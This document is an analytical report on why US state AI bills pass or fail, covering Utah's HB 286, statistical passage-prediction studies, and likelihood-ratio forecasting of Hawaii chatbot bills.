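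Several facts suggest that the memo stopped the bill. The timing fits, and Utah enacts more than half of the bills its members introduce, so a bill that clears committee unanimously would normally have good prospects. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reports that the legislature kept advancing bills on chatbots and deepfakes in the same weeks, so a general reluctance to regulate AI or a shortage of time for AI bills is a less likely explanation.

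There is less direct evidence that federal pressure killed HB 286. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center, told Axios that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." She supported the bill and had a reason to blame its opponents. Snider's motion shows who stopped the bill but not why, and the House could have objected to its penalties or scope. Federal pressure was probably the cause, but confirming that would require a statement from Snider or from members who changed their minds.

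The case also shows that the order's exception for child safety does little to protect a bill that covers frontier models too. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration opposed HB 286 even though its sponsor presented it as a child safety measure. A sponsor who wants the exception might do better to put the child protection rules in a separate bill.

### Did fewer states pass AI laws because of Washington?

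By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 a year earlier, partly because some legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years. Brennen found no simple pattern among the 21 states without a new law, ten of which were still in session. Comparing 2026 with 2024 would be fairer, because the same legislatures met in both years.

If the White House mainly deterred its allies, Republican states should have enacted fewer AI laws. About 61% of the states under full Republican control (14 of 23) had passed one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control (11 of 16). If one fewer Democratic state had passed a law, the gap would have almost disappeared.

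Brennen also found that states with a new AI law stood to receive an average of $742.2 million in BEAD broadband funding, compared with $920.9 million for states without one. We would expect this difference if the threat worked, because states with more to lose would be less likely to pass laws.

Two large states account for most of the gap. California, which received about $1.86 billion, had not enacted an AI law by July but did so in September. Counting it with the states that acted makes the averages $779.6 million for those states and $873.7 million for the rest. (Brennen's article reverses these two figures, but only this order fits the earlier averages.) Texas received about $3.3 billion, more than any other state, and held no regular session in 2026. Without Texas, the average for states that had not acted falls to about $745 million, slightly below the average for those that had.

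These comparisons can't rule out an effect, because they treat every AI law alike. The order targeted states with "onerous" laws, so a state could restrict deepfakes or create a study commission without risking its grants. Federal pressure may have changed which laws states passed more than how many. Brennen notes that legislators were especially active on child safety and data centers, which the order said should be exempt from federal preemption. But these subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway, since parents and electricity customers were already demanding action.

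Legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. Any deterrent effect from federal pressure would therefore have to show up after introduction, as it apparently did in Utah. It would be easiest to find among the frontier model bills that the administration opposed most consistently. Illinois was the only state to enact a broad frontier model bill in 2026, and it did so under full Democratic control and with support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

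## What statistical studies find to predict passage

Utah's HB 286 died after clearing its committee unanimously, in a state that enacts more than half of its bills. Statistical studies compare many bills to find which features usually matter, which a single case can't show. The most successful general model correctly predicts whether a newly introduced state bill will reach the floor about 86% of the time. The studies that cover only AI bills are much smaller, and none reliably predicts whether a particular state AI bill will become law.

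### How to judge a prediction

Accuracy is the share of bills whose outcome a model predicts correctly. A high score is easy to get when most bills fail. By MultiState's count, 12% of AI bills became law in 2025, so predicting failure for every bill would have been 88% accurate.

Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of successful bills and the share of failed bills that the model predicted correctly. The person who always predicts failure gets 0% of the successes and 100% of the failures right, which averages to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

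AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks bills. It is the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen successful bill higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model can rank bills well and still give all of them chances that are too high, so a good AUROC doesn't mean that about 30% of the bills given a 30% chance will pass.

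Several of the studies use a logistic model, which converts a bill's features into a probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, such as 1 if the sponsor sits on the bill's committee and 0 if not. Each w is a weight estimated from past bills, and w₀ sets the starting chance. Suppose w₀ is −2, which gives a bill whose features are all 0 a 12% chance of passing. If a committee seat has a weight of 0.7, z rises to −1.3 and the chance to 21%. That weight doubles any bill's odds (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing), but a bill that started at 1% would rise only to 2%.

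### Predicting floor action from the day of introduction

Eidelman and colleagues trained separate models for each chamber of each state legislature, on about ten sessions of bills per state. A bill counted as a success if it passed its first chamber or received a recorded floor vote. They combined three kinds of model, including a logistic one, and used another logistic model to weight their predictions. To test the result, they divided the bills into ten groups and predicted each group after training on the other nine.

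To find out which information mattered, they gave the models different parts of it.

| What the model knows | Accuracy | Errors per 100 bills | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more common outcome in the chamber | 0.68 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Title and short description | 0.73 | 27 | 0.70 |
| Sponsors | 0.76 | 24 | 0.74 |
| Committee and bill features | 0.81 | 19 | 0.80 |
| Committee, bill and sponsor features | 0.85 | 15 | 0.82 |
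| Everything available at introduction | 0.86 | 14 | 0.85 |
| All of that, plus later procedural events | 0.94 | 6 | 0.97 |

The committee and bill features include which committee received the bill, how often that committee sends bills onward, whether the sponsor has a role on it, when the bill was introduced and whether it has a companion bill. These features eliminated 13 of the 32 errors, while the title and description eliminated five. Adding the text to a model that already had the committee, bill and sponsor features eliminated only about one more.

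These results suggest that who introduces a bill and where it goes matter more than its subject, but the comparison understates the importance of subject. The models used about 35 words per bill, although the bills averaged 11,000. Hawaii's HB 1384 is titled "Relating to Artificial Intelligence," which could describe a study commission or a ban. Leaders also choose committees partly by subject, so a bill's assignment to the technology committee already reflects something about its content.

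Bill text also contains clues about procedure. In New York, the phrases that best predicted floor action included "memorial highway" and wording from budget bills, which legislatures pass routinely. The phrases that predicted failure in several states concerned taxes and education. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that procedural facts predict floor action better than titles do.

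The jump to 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the added events include amendments, votes, committee decisions and readings, up to the point of floor action. A committee's approval is usually the last step before the floor, so including it leaves little to forecast. Eidelman and colleagues added all these events at once, so the contribution of amendments alone is unknown.

Even the 0.86 probably overstates how well a forecaster would do in practice. Random groups mix old and new bills, so a model could learn from bills introduced years after the one it was predicting. The features also include the "current status" of a companion bill and scores for each sponsor's past success, and the paper's description doesn't rule out that these contained information from after the day of introduction.

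Floor action is also far short of enactment. By this measure, Hawaii's HB 1782 and California's SB 1047 were both successes.

#### State differences

A feature that helps predict passage in one state can be nearly useless in another. Titles and descriptions improved predictions by at least 15% in Oregon, Oklahoma and Tennessee, but in Connecticut, Wyoming, Idaho and New Jersey, predictions based on them were worse than always guessing the more common outcome. Bipartisan sponsorship was among the five strongest sponsor features in Missouri, Virginia, Maine and Mississippi, but it ranked below 200th in Hawaii, where Democrats hold nearly all the seats and a Republican cosponsor adds few votes.

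Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party accounted for about 10% of the sponsor model's explanatory power in Kentucky, but ranked near the bottom in Texas, which has weaker legislative parties. Finding a majority-party sponsor first would therefore be less useful to an advocate in Texas than in Kentucky.

Sponsors' membership on the committee accounted for more than 10% of the committee model's explanatory power in Delaware, Connecticut, Maine and South Dakota. Hawaii is among the ten states where this feature ranked lowest, but those ten are listed alphabetically, which suggests a tie, perhaps because the researchers had no membership data for them. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that a committee seat doesn't help in Hawaii.

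### Sponsors with power

Political scientists have measured sponsors' success more directly with the State Legislative Effectiveness Scores, which cover about 1.8 million bills in 97 chambers between 1987 and 2018. Scores average 1 in each chamber and reflect a legislator's share of the chamber's bills at five stages: introduction, committee action, action after committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. Commemorative bills have a weight of 1, substantive bills 5 and the most prominent bills 10.

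In the study that introduced the scores, minority-party members averaged 0.64. Belonging to the majority added 0.37 for otherwise similar members, and chairing a committee added another 0.51. A majority member who chairs a committee therefore scores more than twice as high as an ordinary minority member. Each additional term in office added about 0.03, and a seat on a budget or rules committee added about 0.10. Members near the ideological middle of their chamber also scored higher than those far from it.

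The scores are not passage rates, since a member who files 30 bills and passes three will outscore a colleague who files two similar bills and passes both. Chairs' higher scores may also overstate how much a chair can help a difficult bill, because leaders may promote members who are already good at passing bills, and chairs may put their names on bills that would have passed anyway. A powerful sponsor improves a bill's prospects on average, but all the characteristics in the analysis, together with differences between chambers and years, explained only about 13% of the variation in legislators' scores.

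*When Process Becomes Power* (Howard and Provins, 2026) used the scores to find at what stage the majority's advantage arises. It covered up to 1,026 sessions of individual chambers from 1993 to 2017. The gap between the parties was smallest at introduction, widened through committee and floor action, and then changed little between passage by the chamber and enactment. A minority sponsor's disadvantage therefore seems to arise mostly before the first chamber votes.

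Howard and Provins also counted 28 kinds of rules in each chamber, including whether a majority could deny a bill a hearing. Each additional rule that favored the majority went with an increase of about 0.04 in the average majority member's score, or 4% of the overall average. They expected the effect to be strongest in committee. It was about twice as large there as at introduction but almost the same as at enactment, and the differences among the later stages were well within the margin of error.

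The researchers recorded each chamber's rules once and assumed they stayed the same for 25 years. They also noted only whether a rule existed, not how often leaders used it. Chambers with strong majority rules may differ in other ways that help the majority, so the 4% is an association, not an estimate of the effect of changing a chamber's rules.

### Can a language model predict an AI bill's fate?

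Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested language models on 99 bills, mostly about AI, whose outcomes were already known. Legislators had adopted 38 and let 61 fail. The test is part of PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies from many governments. The researchers measured balanced accuracy:

- A rule that asked only whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86.
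- A language model that read the bill's summary and provisions scored 0.80.
- A model that also read about dated events before the bill scored 0.89.
- A group of eight simulated participants, who discussed the bill for three rounds before a final call combined their views, scored 0.96.

The first rule works because Congress enacts few AI bills, 14 of the 558 that the researchers identified. It can't distinguish between state bills, since it makes the same prediction for all of them. If the rule predicts failure in Congress, it must predict success everywhere else, and MultiState's 2025 figures suggest that prediction would be wrong for 88% of state AI bills.

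The sample is also unusual. For the rule to score 0.86, at least two-thirds of the bills from outside Congress must have passed, compared with about one in eight state AI bills. The sample may include bills from national parliaments, where governments pass most of what they propose, or the researchers may have found more successful bills because those attract more attention. In either case, scores from this sample don't show how well the models would do on a typical state's AI bills.

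The first three scores also differ by only a few bills. Correcting the prediction for one adopted bill raises balanced accuracy by about 1.3 points, and correcting one for a failed bill raises it by 0.8. The model with prior events therefore beat the congressional rule by the equivalent of two to four bills.

Because 64% of bills had no prior events on record, all the improvement from prior events came from the other 36%. The researchers took candidate events from published expert analyses and checked that the quoted evidence appeared in those analyses. They kept 229 events whose source analyses were published after the bill's date. Commentators probably write more about bills that pass, so a long recorded history might hint at the outcome even if every event in it happened before that date.

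A bigger problem for the 0.96 is that the models may have learned the bills' outcomes during training. The researchers acknowledge that this condition used models trained after 64% of the bills. They removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries, but they couldn't remove facts a model had already learned. GPT-3.5, supposedly trained on material up to September 2021, still produced a telltale term for four of six questions about events from 2023 onward.

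The paper's main models, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are also far behind current ones. A newer model might predict passage from a bill's text much better than 0.80 implies, but its training data would also be more likely to include the outcome of an old bill. The cleanest test would be to record a model's predictions in January, before legislators act, and score them after adjournment.

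### Which themes pass, and in which states

In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 bills from the Brookings Institution's tracker into three themes and compared their passage rates as of October 20, 2025. Bills on "responsible governance," which mostly concern how government manages AI, passed most often (44 of 114, or 38.6%). The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust in information, and lowest for bills to protect individuals, for instance in health care decisions.

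Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills pass because they build ordinary institutions and provoke little ideological resistance, whereas bills that protect individuals make legislators decide what is fair to patients and insurers. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. The amount of work a bill demands from companies, or the amount of lobbying against it, could explain the pattern equally well.

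The pass rates are uncertain. About 80% of the transparency bills were still pending, so their final rate could be well above 15.5%. MultiState also found that bills on government's own use of AI passed more often than average, but it put the rate at 20%. The sources conflict more sharply on sexual deepfakes. Denford and colleagues report that in an earlier analysis, none of the bills against nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material had become law. MultiState had counted 68 deepfake laws by August 2025. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, but the Brookings tracker may also have missed laws or recorded them late.

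#### Combinations of state characteristics

Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to explain why some states pass more AI bills. This method looks for combinations of conditions that states with the same outcome share, and doesn't estimate a probability for each bill. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes.

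They found four combinations that went with bills not passing:

- a weak business environment
- a less skilled workforce
- high income in a Democratic-leaning state
- a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state

The outcome "not passed" includes both pending and dead bills, so some apparent effects of wealth or politics may come from carry-over rules.

If each condition is either high or low, six conditions also produce 64 possible combinations, more than the number of states. Many combinations must therefore have no states, and the findings about others can depend on just one or two states.

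Denford and colleagues report that richer and better-educated states had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. They attribute this to crowded agendas and more ambitious bills. A simpler explanation is that several rich states, including New York and Massachusetts, pass few of their bills on any subject, so even a modest AI bill there would face poor odds.

Bill introductions follow almost the opposite pattern. In a companion article, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared bill counts in 43 states with each legislature's professionalism, measured by member pay, staff size and session length. Professional, Democratic-controlled legislatures such as those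 of California, New York and Massachusetts had many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho each had one. Texas and Virginia had more than their professionalism would suggest. Langehennig treats bill counts as a measure of innovation, but they don't show which legislatures pass those bills.

#### The economy and party control

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses NCSL's list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, or 15%. Its logistic models estimate the chance that a state would adopt an AI law in a given year. States were less likely to adopt one when unemployment or inflation was high. States with large economies and those under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to, though the evidence for both was weak. Income per person, the governor's party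 and adoption by neighboring states showed no clear effect.

The researchers think legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs if they promoted AI during hard times. But inflation is a national figure, so the model had only a few different values for it, one for each year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted many legislative sessions. Legislators may have passed fewer AI laws that year because they met less or had more urgent business.

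*Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the article's supplement, reports another model, which estimates how far AI bills advanced. Its scale runs from 0 for a state with no AI bill that year to 4 for a bill that the governor approved, with steps for introduction, passage by one chamber and passage by both. If the coefficients are interpreted with the logistic formula, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about a one-third reduction in the odds of reaching a higher step. Full Democratic control was associated with more than double the odds, but the margin of error runs from no effect to a fivefold increase. The estimate for income was almost exactly zero.

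Because the scale starts at "no bill," it measures both whether anyone introduced an AI bill and whether the bill then advanced. States where Donald Trump won a higher share of the vote had fewer introductions and lower scores on the scale, but his share had no clear effect on whether a state adopted an AI law. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect introductions. The model therefore does little to predict what happens to a bill already in committee.

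### Party votes on AI bills

Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Two readers classified each bill as protecting consumers, for example by banning discriminatory algorithms, or doing something else, usually promoting economic development. On consumer protection bills, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, and conservatives were less likely than liberals. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference.

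That gap seldom decides whether a bill passes. The predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans, so the typical Republican still supported these bills. Most bills that fail never get a final vote, so the roll calls leave them out. Party could matter a great deal when leaders choose which bills to schedule, even if it barely shows up in the votes.

Members of a committee with jurisdiction over a consumer protection bill were also more likely to vote for it. A committee can stop a bill it dislikes, so the bills that reach a final vote are mostly ones that their committees supported. The members' higher support therefore doesn't necessarily mean that committee work persuaded them.

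The parties moved further apart on AI over the period. Early AI votes were less partisan than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. There were few roll calls, so a small number of contested bills could have produced much of the change. In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data ended in 2022. He saw only slight differences between the parties and thought both were eager to attract investment.

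He also said that states were not yet copying each other's AI laws. They have since started to, with New York borrowing from California's frontier model law and Hawaii from New York's law on AI companions. A model trained on bills from 2018 to 2022 would miss any advantage a bill may now gain from matching another state's law.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) that early AI bills attracted both parties because neither party yet owned the issue and sponsors could present a bill as a matter of insurance pricing or another subject that divided the parties less. They call this tactic subsystem shopping. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted AI rules. They say the opportunity shrank as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, companies coordinated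 their lobbying, and legislators moved from soft measures to stricter ones.

Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, and the sample was fairly representative except for a slight excess of Republicans. They chose only bills that had become law, so the cases can show how sponsors kept the support of both parties, but not whether sponsors of failed bills had tried the same thing.

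Later events only partly support the idea that AI is becoming a partisan issue. Both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states have passed chatbot laws, and no one in the Illinois House voted against its frontier model bill. Child safety may be a current example of subsystem shopping, because both parties want credit for it, though it did not keep Utah's HB 286 from failing.

### Where the studies agree

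The table compares the evidence for each feature. The studies measure different outcomes, so agreement among them means that a feature's effect has the same direction, but not necessarily the same size.

| Feature | Evidence that it predicts progress | Limits or conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State and chamber | Floor action rates range from under 15% to about 75% in Eidelman and colleagues | The rule in Le and colleagues only separates Congress from everywhere else |
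| Committee | Strongest group of features at introduction in Eidelman and colleagues | No AI-only study tested it |
| Sponsor's position | Majority members and chairs do better in the effectiveness scores | Importance varies by state, and no AI-only study tested it |
| Later procedural events | Improve predictions in Eidelman and colleagues | Some nearly give away the outcome |
| Subject | Large differences between themes in Denford and colleagues | Adds little in Eidelman and colleagues once the model knows the committee and sponsors |
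| State wealth | Richer states have higher failure rates in Denford and colleagues | No effect of income in Parinandi and colleagues |
| Democratic control | Weakly raises the chance of an AI law in Parinandi and colleagues | AI bills passed less often in Democratic-voting states in 2025 |

The best-supported predictors of passage are a bill's chamber, committee and sponsor. Almost all of the evidence comes from studies of bills in general. The findings probably apply to AI bills, which go through the same committees under the same chairs, but nobody seems to have measured whether a chair's sponsorship helps an AI bill as much as it helps bills on other subjects.

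Studies disagree about how much a bill's subject matters partly because they define "subject" differently. A model that uses the words "artificial intelligence" in a title captures the bill's topic but not the burden it would impose. Denford and colleagues' themes partly separate bills that organize government from bills that regulate companies, which may be why they found a larger difference. Similarly, in MultiState's counts, bills on the state's own use of AI passed at almost twice the rate of bills on health care. Neither comparison accounts for the committee or the sponsor, and bills about government may have more powerful sponsors.

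The findings on party control seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Parinandi and colleagues studied whether a state adopted any AI law in a year, while Winters and Weiland calculated the share of AI bills that passed, which was lower in states that Trump lost. A legislature that introduces 100 AI bills and passes ten counts as an adopter by the first measure but has a pass rate of only 10 percent by the second. In a state such as New York, the legislature is very likely to pass some AI law in a given year, but any particular AI bill will probably fail.

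## What an amendment history can and cannot tell an advocate

In 2025, Hawaii legislators introduced 3,172 bills and sent 322 of them (10.2%) to Governor Josh Green, according to *Hawaii State Director Michael Iosua reports on the 2025 session* (Iosua, 2025), a summary for a small-business lobby. An advocate for or against a new bill there can start from that base rate, about one chance in ten of reaching the governor, and adjust the estimate as the bill's record grows.

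The base rate for a bill should come from its own state. The Washington State Legislature's *Statistical Summary 2025* (2025) shows that the legislature passed 423 of 1,905 bills in 2025, or 22%. The Kansas Legislature's *Summary of Actions on House Bills, Concurrent Resolutions and Resolutions* (2025) shows that 81 of 408 House bills (20%) reached the governor. Hawaii's rate seems stable. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Legislative Statistics* (2026) lists 268 bills passed and 2,459 introduced in 2026, or 11%. A few of the 268, apparently including SB 99, were left over from 2025, so the rate for new bills is slightly lower.

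None of Hawaii's 23 AI bills passed in 2025. At the state's ordinary passage rate of about 10%, two or three would be expected to pass, but all 23 would still fail about one time in twelve. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI bills do worse there, and 10% is a reasonable starting point for estimating their chances too.

### From a base rate to a forecast

The table shows how a Hawaii bill's chances change as it advances.

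| Stage | Bills at this stage | Bills that succeeded | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 2025 | 3,172 | 322 reached the governor | 10% |
| Crossover, 2025 | 685 | 322 reached the governor | 47% |
| Conference, 2023 | 421 | 218 survived | 52% |
| Governor's desk, 2025 | 322 | 313 became law | 97% |

The crossover figure is the sum of the 309 Senate bills and 376 House bills reported in The Garden Island's *Plan to raise hotel room tax for climate change among surviving bills* (2025). It is slightly low because budget bills crossed later, as listed in the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Addendum to Crossover Bills* (2025). The count of new laws comes from Civil Beat's *Hawaiʻi Lawmakers Introduce A Lot Of Bills. See Whose Pass — And Fail* (2025).

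Rates from different years are only roughly comparable. A bill's chance of becoming law barely rises between crossover and conference, even though a bill in conference has also survived the second chamber's committees. This is probably because 2023 was a worse year for bills. Green signed 263 that year, while 313 became law in 2025, so a bill that reached conference in 2025 probably had better odds than the 52% from 2023.

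A likelihood ratio measures how far a sign should move a forecast. It is the share of successful bills that show the sign, divided by the share of failed bills that show it. To use it, an advocate converts the chance into odds and multiplies:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Crossover is strong evidence in a bill's favor. All 322 successful bills in 2025 had to cross over, but only 363 of the 2,850 others (12.7%) did, so the likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 12.7, or about 7.9. A new bill's odds of success are 322 to 2,850, or 0.113. Multiplying by 7.9 gives odds of 0.89, or a 47% chance, matching the table.

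Referral to a money committee is a weak sign, with a ratio near 1, because leaders initially gave about two-thirds of the bills (2,141 of 3,172) such a referral. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 322 successful bills were among them. If all 322 were, the ratio would be 1.6 and a referred bill would have a 15% chance of success. If only half were, the ratio would be 0.7 and the chance 7.5%. Bills that spend money need the referral, so half is probably too low.

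Multiplying the ratios for several signs works only if the signs are independent, and in a legislature they rarely are. Suppose half of all bills get a hearing. Nearly every successful bill needs one, so a hearing would raise a bill's chance of success from 10% to about 20%, which multiplies its odds by about 2.3. An advocate who multiplied the odds by 2.3 for the hearing and again by 7.9 for crossover would forecast 67%. The right answer is still 47%, because a bill that crossed over had almost certainly had its hearing already.

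### Two chatbot bills with the same forecast

In 2026 this method would have given HB 1782, the bill on minors and AI companions, the same chance as SB 3001 for almost the whole session. Both started near 10%, rose to about 47% when they crossed over on March 10, and passed the other chamber on April 14.

PRIA, a bill-tracking service, counts 246 votes for SB 3001 across its roll calls and none against. No one voted against HB 1782 either, and both bills had placeholder dates. The difference between them became visible only in late April, when SB 3001's conferees met and HB 1782 still had no Senate conferees.

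An advocate could have favored SB 3001 earlier because of its sponsor. PRIA appears to list Senator Jarrett Keohokalole first among the bill's eight sponsors. He chaired the Senate's consumer protection committee and later led the Senate's conferees. Statistical studies find that chairs' bills do better, although the size of the advantage in Hawaii is unknown. Civil Beat found that veteran legislators and committee chairs introduced and passed the most bills in 2025, but a legislator who files more bills will usually pass more of them.

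Someone who wanted any chatbot law should have forecast the chance that at least one of the two bills would pass. If the bills were independent and each had a 47% chance, that chance would be 72%. They were not independent, because legislators who wanted a law needed only one of them and opponents of regulation could object to both. Still, the chance of getting a law was higher than either bill's own chance of passing.

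Outside events can also change a bill's prospects before anything appears in its record. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. The verdict may have made a child safety law easier to pass. The final text of SB 3001 cites it among its findings, but the last draft of HB 1782, from April 10, does not. An advocate reading only the drafts would have learned of the verdict only after the conferees had agreed.

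### What each sign is worth

The table ranks eight signs by how much they should change a forecast of passage. Only the money referral has data limiting how much weight it should get. The ranking of the other seven is a judgment based on a few cases each.

| Sign | Effect on the chance of passage | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's public opposition | Large fall, unless overrides are common | The text will probably have to change |
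| Hearing scheduled | May double it early in a session | The chair is willing to spend time on the bill |
| Public agreement by a former opponent | Probably a large rise | Which duties the opponent can accept |
| Study substitute | Small, direction unclear | Companies would have no new duties |
| Deletion of enforcement | Small, direction unclear | The law may be weaker |
| Referral to a money committee | Small | Who could stop the bill later |
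| Lopsided vote | Almost none | Leaders allowed a vote |
| Placeholder effective date | Almost none | The first chamber wants another say |

A governor's opposition can stop a bill before a floor vote, as in Connecticut, or force a rewrite, as in New York. That opposition matters less where legislators often override vetoes. In 2025, the Kansas legislature overrode eight of the governor's ten vetoes of House bills.

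A governor's stated reason for a veto is a poorer guide for advocates than the opposition to the bill. An advocate who had rewritten SB 1047 to meet Newsom's main objection would have removed its size test, but Newsom accepted a similar test a year later in SB 53.

A hearing matters most when many similar bills have none. Because a chair may schedule a hearing late, the lack of one becomes decisive only as a deadline approaches. In Hawaii's records, "deferred" can mean that a committee rejected a bill or that it postponed the bill to a specific time. Committees deferred HB 2500 and SB 2967 indefinitely, which ended them. But according to PRIA's history of HB 1782, two Senate committees deferred it until 9:30 a.m. on April 7, 2026, and then approved it.

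OpenAI had opposed bills like Illinois's SB 315 elsewhere, and its endorsement probably helped the bill pass with audits intact. Support from a former opponent is a strong sign for a bill only if the opponent commits to it publicly. Otherwise an advocate is relying on someone else's account of a private conversation.

Hawaii's HB 2458 would have stopped grocery stores from using customers' purchase histories, loyalty data and location to charge them different prices. Fukumoto writes that it passed four House committees and the full House, then died in the Senate after an amendment reduced it to a study. Virginia's HB 797, which called for a study from the start, became law. Cutting a bill down may satisfy its opponents, but it also removes its supporters' reasons to work for it.

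SB 3001 became law after conferees deleted its enforcement clause, while HB 1782 kept penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day and died. The conferees deleted the clause on the day they approved the final text, too late for the change to help an advocate forecast the bill's fate. The deletion is more useful for judging the law's strength, but an advocate still has to check whether another statute supplies penalties, as Hawaii's consumer protection law appears to do for SB 3001.

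A bill that was never referred to a money committee can still need the money chairs' consent. At an April 2025 conference on SB 382, transcribed by Civil Beat, Senator Angus McKelvey said the bill had no fiscal impact and had not gone to a money committee. Even so, the conferees were hoping House Finance would release it, and it did not. An advocate who relied on the referral list would not have expected House Finance to be able to block the bill.

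Lopsided favorable votes and placeholder dates are too common among advancing bills to show which ones will later fail. A close vote or a string of "aye with reservations" votes is rarer and therefore more informative.

### How published readings of AI amendments turned out

People who follow AI bills often interpret an amendment before the outcome is known. Several of these interpretations can now be compared with what happened later.

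New York Assemblymember Clyde Vanel thought he and the industry had agreed on the wording of the AI accuracy notice, but Governor Hochul was not part of that agreement, and she vetoed the bill.

The New York Law Journal compared the text of the amended RAISE Act with California's law and found little difference. The act's sponsor, Alex Bores, was in effect predicting that other states would go further, as Illinois then did. The two readings seemed to conflict, but the first was about the act's text and the second was about what other states would do.

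The return of audits in Illinois also weakens the criticism that SB 53's sponsors had traded away the substance of SB 1047, but no state now has SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

No one can yet check TechNet's warning that the Illinois auditors would have to make subjective judgments, because the audits begin in 2028.

The conferees on SB 3001 added a finding to its final text that warns against collecting identity documents to verify age. *We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI* (Fukumoto, 2026) connects this concern with legislators' reluctance to pass bills requiring age checks before children can download social media apps. The concern was probably real, but the dates weaken the connection. The social media bills never left committee, and the conferees approved the finding only on April 29. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 25–0 for HB 1782, which required companies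 to determine whether a user was a minor.

A similar mistake occurred with tax bills. A midsession column in the Hawaiʻi Free Press (2026) called a proposed surtax on gasoline-powered cars "a bit scarier" than a ticket surcharge because legislators had blanked out its rates. *What's Dead* (Yamachika, 2026) listed both bills as dead by late April. Blanking out the rates allowed for a larger tax without making the bill more likely to pass.

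### Inferring motives from silence

An official record usually shows that a chair did not act, but not why. Advocates tend to assume the chair was hostile to the bill. In March 2026, critics accused Hawaii's Senate leaders of using the money committee to kill reform bills. Civil Beat's *The Sun Is Still Shining For Key Reform Bills Halfway Through Session* (2026) reports that Donovan Dela Cruz, the committee's chair, denied it and said the state had to be realistic about what it could afford. Senate President Ronald Kouchi said that if he had to choose, he would put serving the most vulnerable ahead of public financing of elections.

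Kouchi gave cost as a reason, though opponents may not believe it. A bill for full public financing later died without a House hearing, while a cheaper expansion of the existing program passed. That outcome fits Kouchi's explanation, but it also fits the theory that incumbents dislike paying for challengers' campaigns, since a small program threatens them less.

The amendment that turned HB 2458 into a study raises the same problem. A reader who commented on Fukumoto's column saw it as a way for senators to avoid a visible "no" vote. But a senator who wanted the bill dead could have left it without a hearing. The amendment may equally have been a failed compromise. To choose between these explanations, an advocate would need the testimony, the committee's report and, preferably, an answer from the chair.

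### Looking only at famous bills

SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 24-205 all reached a governor. An advocate who studies only these bills will overestimate the importance of vetoes and last-minute bargaining. Of the 2,859 Hawaii bills from 2025 that did not become law that year, about 2,490 (87%) had not crossed over to the second chamber, and at most nine (0.3%) failed after reaching the governor. In California's 2023–24 session, vetoes accounted for about 12% of failures.

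Famous bills also make narrowing look more effective than it is. Reporters cover a broad bill that fails and a narrower one that succeeds the next year. Narrow bills that never get a hearing receive little coverage, so the comparison leaves out the cases in which removing duties achieved nothing.

### Dead bills whose text survives

A policy can survive the death of a bill that proposes it. In March 2025, The Garden Island listed HB 1077, a hotel tax increase to pay for climate projects, as failing, and SB 1396, which had much the same purpose, as passing. Conferees later agreed on a version of SB 1396, according to *Hawaii lawmakers scurry to advance flurry of bills past key deadline*. This was Governor Green's third attempt to fund such projects. His idea of charging tourists had died in the 2023 session, months before the Maui wildfires made it more urgent.

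The ban on personalized grocery prices also had a split record. Fukumoto writes in her column on AI that a committee deferred a Hawaii bill on the subject at its first hearing stage, but in her account of HB 2458, that bill reached the Senate. She is probably describing two different bills. Someone who found only the deferred bill would have badly underestimated support for the ban.

Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson measured how often this happens in Congress. They used software that compares texts much as plagiarism detectors do to find "hitchhikers," bills that become law as provisions of other bills. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that about half of all the bills that became law over two decades were hitchhikers. About 300 of the 10,000 bills in a typical Congress become law. If those 300 all passed on their own, counting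 hitchhikers would raise the success rate from 3% to about 6%.

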